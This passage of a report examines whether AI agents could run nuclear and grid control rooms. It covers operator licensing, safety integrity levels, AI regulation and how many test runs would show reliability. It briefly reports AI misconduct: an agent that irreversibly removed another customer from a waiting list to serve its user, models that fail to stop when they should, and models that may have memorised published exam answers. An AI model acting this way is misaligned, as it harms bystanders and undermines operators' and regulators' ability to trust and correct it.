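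Neither assumption is safe for an agent. Gemini 4 Argon beat people on Linux tasks but failed most iOS tasks, and no examiner would expect that gap in a person. GPT-5.5 did far better on separate laboratory subtasks than on full workflows. The walkthrough part of the operating test consists of separate jobs like those subtasks, so it could easily overstate an agent's ability.

The written examination would be even less informative. Current models would probably do well on it, but as the SEAM results showed, a model that knows when to stop may still not stop. The NRC also publishes past examinations, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Under Part 55, an examination is compromised if any activity, intentional or not, affected its fairness, and training on the questions would arguably qualify.

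The content of the examination would have to change too. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a supporting document for guidance on new examination programmes, acknowledges that the existing methods are based largely on the jobs people do at today's reactors. An agent's examination would need to concentrate on the mistakes agents make, such as confusing tags that differ by one letter or clicking on a screen that has changed since the screenshot.

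The simulator test is the best argument for the licensing model. It measures what the applicant does when things go wrong, on displays that match the plant's, and experts decide in advance which actions are critical. The test doesn't require knowing how the applicant reasons, which nobody can inspect directly in human operators either. An agent could also be tested on hundreds of scenarios, rather than the few a person is given.

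The form of the licence would also suit an agent well, because it is narrow, it expires, and the NRC can suspend it. A licence isn't transferable, so a new version of the model would be a new applicant, even if the developer described the change as minor. Part 55 lets the NRC waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but an earlier version's good record would be a poor reason to waive them for a new one.

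A licence also makes an individual accountable. Operators who wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties, but these would have no effect on an AI agent. Responsibility for its errors would have to fall on the supervising operator or the company, and it would be unfair to hold an operator responsible for an error they had no practical chance to catch.

### Approving safety equipment

Equipment standards assume that things fail. The main general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electronic and programmable safety systems. The details here are from its 2010 edition. Nuclear plants have their own related standards, which follow much the same reasoning.

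The work begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers identify what could go wrong in the plant, such as a valve sticking open or a pump running dry, and estimate how often each hazard would cause harm without protection. They then compare that estimate with the harm they are willing to tolerate to determine how reliable the safety function must be.

In the earlier tank example, an operator answering an alarm cut overflows from one a year to one in ten years. If the company will accept at most one overflow in 2,000 years, it also needs an automatic shut-off that fails no more than once in every 200 times it has to act, a failure probability of 0.005.

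The standard divides such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The middle column is for functions needed at most once a year, and the last column is for functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
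| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The shut-off therefore needs SIL 2. For a simple device, engineers can estimate the failure probability as

average probability of failure when needed ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and T is the time between full tests. If the shut-off fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, the result is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is just good enough. If they test it every three years, the result is 0.015 and the shut-off only reaches SIL 1.

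#### Random and systematic failures

This formula applies to random hardware failures, such as a worn valve or a burnt-out component. These failures happen at unpredictable times, but engineers can measure their rate across many similar parts.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance instructions. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, even if technicians replace the part with an identical one. If a programmer wrote "greater than" where "less than" belonged, every copy of the shut-off has the error, however often technicians test the valve. For most such mistakes, IEC 61508 requires developers to follow a controlled process, trace each requirement through to the code and its tests, and use stricter methods at higher SILs, rather than rely on a measured failure rate. A SIL therefore depends on how developers built the system as well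 as how often it should fail.

#### Keeping protection separate

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the operator and the shut-off, as in the tank calculation, is valid only if they fail independently. If the same level sensor feeds the control system, the alarm and the shut-off, a fault in that sensor can make all three fail. US design rules for reactors require protection systems to be separate enough from control systems that adequate protection still works when a control system fails.

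An agent could undermine this separation without any change to the equipment. If the same agent fills the tank and answers the alarm, one misunderstanding could lead it to overfill the tank and dismiss the warning, so the company can no longer count the alarm as a separate safeguard. The shut-off may then have to act once a year instead of once in ten years, which would reduce the expected interval between overflows from 2,000 years to 200. If the agent can also bypass the shut-off from its screen, the interval is even shorter.

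### Would the equipment rules work for an agent?

An agent's wrong actions are systematic failures, even when they look random. The agent may act differently on the same screen because its software picks among likely outputs by chance. Removing that chance would make the agent repeat its actions, but it could still repeat a wrong one. Engineers also can't treat the agent's error rate like a valve's, because the rate depends on which screens and events the agent encounters.

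The methods for controlling systematic failures don't work well for AI agents. Engineers can specify that the shut-off closes the valve when the level passes 90%, then find the lines of code that do it. "Choose the right procedure when several alarms sound" is far harder to specify, and no identifiable part of a neural network corresponds to it. IEC 61508 also recommends checking that tests exercise every branch of a program. But a neural network performs largely the same calculations whether it picks the right valve or the wrong one, so a handful of screenshots could exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about the agent's judgment.

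IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. More recent AI standards address the problem directly, but they don't supply the missing specification.

The equipment model is much more promising if the agent is part of the normal control system and has no access to the protection system. Engineers can then list every command available on the agent's screens and ask what would happen if the agent sent it at the worst moment, as they would for a faulty controller. The list is long but finite, and they can work through it without predicting why the agent might err. Combinations of commands are harder to analyze, and an agent's errors are more likely than a fault like a stuck valve to come in sequences where each step looks reasonable.

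IEC 61508 already allows for control systems that nobody has qualified for safety. A plant may assume that such a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) at best, and it needs evidence even for that. An agent that sends one dangerous command a month wouldn't meet this modest standard, and the protection system would have to act far more often than its designers planned.

### Testing the crew and the control room together

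A third kind of review, for control-room design, examines people and equipment together. NUREG-0711 is the NRC's guide for reviewing how a plant accounts for human abilities. Its third revision, from 2012, has 12 elements, including task analysis, staffing, screen design, procedures and training.

The most relevant element is integrated system validation, in which crews who represent the plant's future operators handle normal operation, equipment failures and accidents on a realistic simulator. The reviewers want acceptance criteria set beforehand for what happens to the plant and for the crew's actions, workload and understanding of the situation. If a crew fails because two displays look alike, the designers must address the displays, even if a more careful crew would have coped.

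This method supported a plan by the reactor developer NuScale to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. The NRC accepted the plan in 2021, after simulator trials with crews. The traditional rules would have required a much larger crew for that many reactors.

Validation could accommodate an agent more naturally than the other two models because it tests whether the whole system works. A crew could run the feedwater procedure with an agent that stops halfway or opens the wrong valve, and reviewers would see whether anyone notices in time. Reviewers could also run the same fault scenarios without the agent to see whether it helped.

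Such trials are short and usually involve too few crews to measure rare errors. Operators who have worked with an agent for three days will probably watch it closely, but after six months in which it makes no mistakes, they may barely check it. The last of the 12 elements in NUREG-0711 is monitoring human performance once the plant is running. With an agent in the control room, this monitoring could reveal problems that no earlier trial would.

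## What do current AI rules and guidance require?

Most AI guidance for plants and grids is voluntary and was written mainly for software that predicts or advises, not for an agent that works an operator's screens. The main binding AI law is the European Union's AI Act, but its requirements for critical infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. Until then, older rules on nuclear safety, grid reliability and cybersecurity are more likely to stop a plant from using an agent.

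### Allied guidance on operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, including an operator's screens. The most detailed official advice on using AI there is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The four principles are:

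- Understand AI, including how it fails, and train staff so that they can still run the plant without it.
- Consider whether AI suits the job, or whether established technology would do it, and control where the plant's data goes.
- Establish governance and assurance, which includes testing AI away from live equipment first.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people stay involved in critical decisions and the plant can carry on when the AI fails.

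The agencies state that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, not cybersecurity.

The guidance doesn't define a safety decision. Deciding how to restore feedwater during an accident surely is one, but slightly adjusting a feedwater valve during normal operation may not be. For routine adjustments like this, the relevant advice is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who can intervene in its decisions. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't specify how much time or information the human in the loop needs, so someone who approves an action every few seconds without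 checking it properly might still count as one.

According to the guidance, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The model arranges industrial systems in levels from sensors and valves (level 0) to company-wide business networks (level 5). Operator interfaces are at level 2, so a computer-use agent in a control room would work at least two levels below where language models are typically used. The guidance is describing current practice, not prohibiting use at lower levels, but this explains why so little of its advice covers agents that operate software through its interface.

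The agencies prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to their own systems. This recommendation would be awkward for an agent that runs in a developer's data centre, because the agent could receive screenshots from the plant but couldn't send clicks back.

The agencies recommend testing the AI first on purpose-built test systems, then on realistic non-production equipment, and only then on the live plant. The company should know the conditions in which the AI fails, and compare its false alarms with the number of real problems. For example, if ten of 10,000 readings are abnormal and an agent that checks readings wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, the crew gets about 100 false reports and at most ten real ones. The guidance sets no pass mark and creates no legal obligations.

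### Newer guidance on agents

In May 2026, six agencies from five of those countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

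This guidance is for critical infrastructure companies among others, but it covers ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the 2025 principles for governing AI in OT. Some of its advice is hard to apply in a control room. It recommends that an uncertain agent stop and call a person by default, which is sensible when the agent is reading gauges. But stopping halfway through restoring feedwater could leave the plant worse off, so someone would have to work out a safe stopping point for every step.

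The agencies also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person join them in approving high-stakes ones. Copies of a model tend to share errors, so approval by several agents would probably add less protection than the same number of independent approvals.

Their recommendation to use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more useful for a plant. STPA is a method for finding dangerous interactions between people, software and equipment. An analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the feedwater valve, the analysis would show that it is dangerous for an agent never to open the valve, or to open it after the steam generator has dried out.

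The agencies write that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate the security of agents reliably. This is a strong reason for caution, although it concerns security rather than everyday accuracy.

Later publications haven't relaxed this position. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and then couldn't undo it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports ten voluntary practices from three US agencies for preparing for and recovering from such incidents. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning. The guide would cover industrial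 control systems and extend NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

### The NRC and its partners

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI set out four levels of autonomy, above a level 0 with no AI:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | Assists with work that doesn't affect plant safety or control | Decide |
| 2. Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control | Check them and carry them out |
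| 3. Operation | Makes decisions and carries them out | Supervise |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Runs the system and adapts to changes | Not needed |

The plan calls these levels notional and attaches no requirements to them. A computer-use agent that waits for approval before each click doesn't fit neatly into one level, because a person vets the action, as at level 2, but the agent carries it out, as at level 3. This difference matters because an operator who approves "open valve A" may not notice that the agent then clicked on valve B. The agent couldn't make this mistake if the operator did the clicking.

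The agency also reviewed whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them "generally sufficient", with some areas needing clarification. (The agency's website now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, because of an executive order in September 2026, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains.)

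"Generally sufficient" means that the NRC could review an AI system under its current rules, not that an agent would pass. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight kinds of possible gap, affecting 71 guides. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide assumes that a person does the work. Others are testing programmes, before a plant starts up and while it runs, that might leave out AI. Another concerns breathable air. Nuclear Engineering International explains that guides on control-room conditions protect the people inside, and might have to focus on protecting equipment if nobody were there.

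The working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred various forms of guidance and ranked new rulemaking, reliance on outside AI standards and leaving things as they are among the least desirable. It was also considering proposals for guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design, both of which an agent would need. Dennis acknowledges that, for now, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete. In early November 2026 the NRC still described its review as a foundation for future work on particular applications.

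Other binding rules already apply. 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant make some changes without asking the NRC first, but not if, for example, a change could make important safety equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed. A plant would find it hard to pass that test for an agent with access to feedwater controls, because it would have to show what the agent's wrong actions could do. The NRC's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to defend against attacks on digital systems connected with safety, which could include the agent's computer.

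In September 2024 the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging a use of AI by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. A failure in the inspection round would not be very serious, so an agent could safely have fairly high autonomy there. Restoring feedwater would need a much stronger case for autonomy because a failure would be serious. The paper also covers human factors, system design, managing AI over its lifetime and safety cases. It sets out principles rather than requirements, but British and Canadian plants would be unwise to ignore it because their own regulators co-wrote it.

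Regulators have since tried out a concrete example. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise, run by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, on AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. Such monitoring is much closer to the inspection round than to moving a valve. The research institute RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute also have a project on AI in national infrastructure more generally. These projects could inform later rules but don't impose any.

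### Real-time grid operation

The standards of NERC, the body that certifies grid operators, are mandatory in the United States. Energy Central points out that most of NERC's cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

The CIP rules would still make an agent hard to install. A device generally counts as a critical cyber asset if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open circuit breakers from a control centre would almost certainly qualify. The company would then have to control access to the agent, record its software configuration and authorise changes. For the most important control centres, the company would usually have to test each change before using it. *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that companies may struggle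 to meet such requirements with models that developers update often. A fixed version running on site would be easier to manage than a cloud service that changes every few weeks.

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as a tool to support operators, who remain responsible for decisions. That fits NERC's requirement for certified staff. But NERC has no separate standard for AI, and Mondaq asks whether a violation caused by an AI decision would bring the same enforcement as one caused by a person. It probably would, since the duties fall on the company in either case.

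As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, though Arizona's had opened an inquiry. The industry is writing its own guidance. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports on a project by the Electric Power Research Institute, with NERC among more than 25 founding members. The project is meant to produce a list of failure modes and autonomy levels, templates for recording evidence and an open-source assessment toolkit. The templates may be the most useful part for a grid company considering an agent, because they would set out what the developer and the company each have to document.

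### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies that supply or use AI in the EU. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

An agent that restores feedwater appears to count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people. A company might still claim that the agent is ordinary operating equipment. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't needed for it to function, and a power plant can't run without feedwater control. The company would take a considerable risk by relying on this claim, because recitals help courts interpret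 a law but can't override its articles.

Even a listed use may be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because the AI only does a narrow procedural task or prepares information for a person to assess. The company has to document that conclusion before it puts the system on the market or into service.

#### Who checks the system

Before supplying a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, training and test data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, the provider does the assessment without an outside body. The provider examines its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and registers the system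 with national authorities.

This is much weaker than a reactor operator's examination, in which the regulator approves the test. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy, and only requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level and declare it. Some oversight requirements are more demanding. The people supervising the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider would have to establish what counts as a safe state when an agent is halfway through a feedwater procedure.

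If a plant uses a general-purpose agent to restore feedwater, and the agent's developer never offered it for high-risk work, the Act transfers the provider's duties to the plant, even if the plant didn't intend to become the provider. The developer must normally help by supplying information, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk use. In that case, the plant could have to document a model whose training data it has never seen.

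A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance. Replacing the underlying model would very likely count as a substantial modification. The company using the system also has duties, such as assigning competent people to supervise it and keeping its logs for at least six months.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, largely because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. Products with AI safety components, such as some pressure equipment, have until 2 August 2028. For those products, an outside body does the assessment where existing product law requires it.

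### Standards for AI in safety functions

Companies that want to use AI in protective equipment can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It complements IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, but contains no requirements. It first classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function. The AI may be part of the function, may only have helped engineers develop it, may be outside it but able to affect it, or may be separated well enough that it cannot affect the function.

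An agent running the feedwater system would usually be outside the safety function but could still affect it, because each mistake could force the protection system to act. If the company claimed the agent's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, the agent would become part of the safety function and face much stricter scrutiny.

The report then divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that provide enough assurance. For Class III, no known set of methods does. A small, fixed model that classifies vibration readings might qualify for Class II. A large language model choosing which valve to open would probably be in Class III today, because nobody can write a complete specification for it.

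The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples in separate parts. The specification would still be voluntary for a plant unless a regulator, law or contract required it.

### Aviation's approach

Aviation regulators have the most developed method for assuring machine-learning systems. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on "learning assurance", which uses evidence about data and training because requirements for these systems can't be traced to individual lines of code.

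For a camera system that finds runways, for example, the developer first defines the conditions in which it must work, such as altitude, weather and runway type. The developer then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions, and keeps the two sets separate. After training, engineers verify the model, then verify it again once it runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting it for that computer can change its behaviour. In flight, the system has to detect when conditions fall outside those it was built for.

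The equivalent for a control-room agent would be a list of displays, plant states and alarm rates, with tests covering all of them. A plant could write the list and run the tests, but it couldn't show that the training data covered the same conditions, because the developers of the strongest models don't publish that data and the models learned most of their skills in other settings.

EASA's paper is also too narrow for a computer-use agent. It covers systems that assist or work with people, but not advanced automation, and only two established kinds of machine learning, both of which fix the model before use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise treats systems that have stopped learning separately from those that keep learning in service. A plant could adopt the fixed-model rule by forbidding its agent to learn from one shift to the next. In November 2025, EASA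 proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

### The inspection round and the feedwater valve

The table applies the main instruments to the two example tasks at a nuclear plant.

| Instrument | Reading 29 values | Moving the feedwater valve |
|---|---|---|
| NRC operator rules | Not forbidden, since reading isn't working the controls | Unresolved, both for this valve and for software |
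| CISA | Acceptable after testing, with people checking | Advised against if the agent makes safety decisions or acts without a human in the loop |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Acceptable if the task is low-risk and the data non-sensitive | Outside the recommended uses, and any high-impact action needs prior approval |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk if people make the safety judgements | Probably high-risk, but allowed after the provider's own assessment |

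None of the rules or guidance covered here forbids an agent from doing the inspection round, but some of the readings are legally required. US plant licences require regular "channel checks", traditionally every 12 hours, which compare an instrument's reading with those of other instruments measuring the same thing. The standard definition calls for an assessment "by observation" but doesn't specify that a person must do it. The NRC's review identified this kind of implied manual action. A plant must also keep complete and accurate records, so if an agent read tag A as tag B, the plant would be responsible for the false entry.

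For the valve, the hardest questions are what error rate is acceptable for an agent and how long an operator needs to check a proposed action for approval to be meaningful. Current AI rules and guidance don't define either. A regulator that already accepts automatic feedwater controllers would still want evidence that an agent is reliable enough, and current AI rules don't specify how much evidence is needed.

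## How many tests would show that an agent is reliable enough?

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a plant would need about 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. A plant could do that many runs on a simulator, but making them independent and realistic enough for the result to apply to the real control room is harder. No practical amount of testing could show that an agent is as reliable as an aircraft's flight computer has to be.

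### The basic calculation

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. If n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, an agent as bad as p would pass the test only one time in 20. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 divided by p. The table also shows how many runs the plant needs if it accepts one or two failures.

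| Failure probability to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The three rows show the upper limits of SIL 2, 3 and 4, although a SIL also depends on how developers built the system. SPAR-H gives an operator a 0.004 probability of failure when opening the feedwater valve. To show that an agent fails less often than that, the plant would need 748 runs without a failure.

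Before testing starts, the plant has to decide how many failures it will accept. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 runs, where one failure is allowed. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent ten times better than required would still fail the 2,995-run test about 26% of the time. Allowing one failure but requiring 4,742 runs cuts this to about 8%, so the extra runs may be worth paying for. If each run takes half an hour, 2,995 runs take 62 days on one simulator running continuously. At 30 turns per run and the 70 cents per turn that Opus 4.8 cost on *OSWorld 2.0*, the model cost for those runs would be about $63,000.

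### Repeating the same scenarios

A plant could reach 3,000 runs by writing 100 scenarios and running each one 30 times. But an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so a repeat provides less information than a new scenario. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their usual correction is

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

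where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs carry the information of 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194 independent ones. If all of them succeed, the plant can rule out a failure rate of about 1.5%, not 0.1%.

More repeats barely help, because even an infinite number of runs on those 100 scenarios would count as only 200 independent tests. Running 1,000 scenarios three times each would count as 1,500. But the scenarios have to differ in ways that affect how the agent performs, and changing only the starting pressure may amount to another repeat. Treating each of the 29 readings in an inspection round as a separate test would also inflate the count, because one misunderstanding could spoil several readings.

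The correction is only a rough guide here. Statisticians designed it for the precision of an average, and a test without failures gives no way to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs.

Repeating tests is still the best way to find intermittent failures. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. Its overall quality score hardly changed between runs, so the average gave little sign of this variation.

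### How much agents vary from run to run

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs (pass^8), but an almost 100% chance of succeeding in at least one (pass@8). Best-of-three scoring, which RealGUINoise used, overstates reliability in the same way as pass@8. An agent that does one inspection round a day can fail at most about one round in 7,100 if it is to have a 95% chance of completing a year without an error. Showing that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 21,300 rounds without a failure.

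Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but solved only about 36% all ten times. They also ran three models three times on each task:

| Model | Average success | All three runs succeed | All three, with cosmetic screen changes | All three, with clearer instructions |
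|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Claude succeeded three times in a row on 61.2% of tasks. If every task were equally hard for it, that figure would be only 35% (0.702 cubed), so its failures are concentrated on certain tasks. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which is a common statistical assumption, the first two columns imply a within-task correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 for these models. The 0.5 in the earlier example was therefore not too high, at least for office tasks. An agent that rarely fails might have a different correlation.

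Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the scripts that score the tasks to help write them, so the instructions gave the agent some idea of what would be checked. But a plant could legitimately do the same, because a good procedure already states what the operator should see after each step.

Removing the randomness in how a model chooses its words did not make agents consistent. In tests on three smaller models, it helped two and hurt the third. With the randomness removed, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded in 29.0% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 20.5% of tasks. A plant therefore can't assume that one test run will predict all later runs, even with randomness switched off.

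Newer agents' results still vary between runs on other kinds of work. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent had three attempts at each of 107 planning and optimisation problems. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests computer-use agents on business software. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another run. Many papers report a single run without mentioning this variation, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

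### Why testing can't show very high reliability

The classic argument about the limits of testing comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester had no opinion about it beforehand. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

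After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. Civil aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A tester would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion. Better statistical methods can't make up for the missing evidence.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from expected test times. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

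They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and are quick to test. In their example, each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month needs 16 days.

An agent that restores feedwater only after a loss of feedwater partly fits this exception, because the plant would rarely need it but each test would take perhaps half an hour. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would be expensive but feasible. The tests would take about 15,000 simulator hours, or six days on 100 copies of the simulator.

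An agent that adjusts controls all day is more like the flight computer. Showing that it meets even the modest limit IEC 61508 sets for ordinary control systems, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That is 34 years on one simulator or about four months on 100. Speeding up the simulated plant wouldn't help, because the model would still run at its usual speed and would have less time to respond than in a real plant.

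Standards reflect these limits. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), however well it did in tests.

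### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the test results. But someone can get the answer they want by assuming a convenient prior.

Even when an expert is confident that an agent rarely fails, the chance of failure may be much higher than that belief suggests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some uncertainty about dependability claims is inevitable and needs formal treatment. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At worst, the remaining 5% is the probability that the agent always fails. The chance that the next attempt fails could then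 be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%.

Conservative Bayesian inference applies this kind of caution to test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer. For example, let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The plant wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. After n clean runs, the worst-case confidence is

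θ × 0.9999^n / (θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

| Prior confidence θ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 20% | 4,810 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident in an agent needs almost three-quarters fewer than the 2,995 runs, but one who is only 50% confident needs slightly more than the basic calculation requires. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a current agent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the developer's record as one possible basis. If all n earlier products met the target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight approved versions of an agent, all proven to fail less than once in 10,000 runs, would therefore justify 90% confidence. No developer has such a record for control-room work, and a new model may differ too much from earlier ones for the record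 to apply.

When prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessment can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands software must handle before an assessor can give it about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. An ordinary Bayesian assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A conservative assessor who states only part of that belief needs 46,861 in one example. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. These higher totals assume that fixing the fault changed nothing, which is more cautious than ignoring the failure and starting again.

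If the assessor states only the belief used in the table, one failure would ruin the argument. In the worst case, all of the assessor's prior confidence rested on the agent being perfect, which the failure disproves. The assessor can avoid this by also stating that the agent is almost certainly not perfect, which should be easy to say of an AI agent.

When test runs may be correlated, a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is probably because a very long string of successes could also come from an unreliable system whose runs repeat one another.

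Conservative Bayesian methods are therefore only a partial answer to Littlewood and Strigini. They let a plant use good evidence without exaggerating it. But Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that at very high levels of reliability, the result depends strongly on the prior beliefs, so the plant still has to do most of the work of justifying the claim.

### When the tests don't match the plant

All these calculations assume that each kind of scenario makes up about the same share of the tests as it does of real operation. Suppose an agent fails in one of every ten alarm floods and never fails otherwise. If floods make up 1% of the test runs but 5% of the situations it faces at the plant, its measured failure rate is 0.1% and its real rate is 0.5%.

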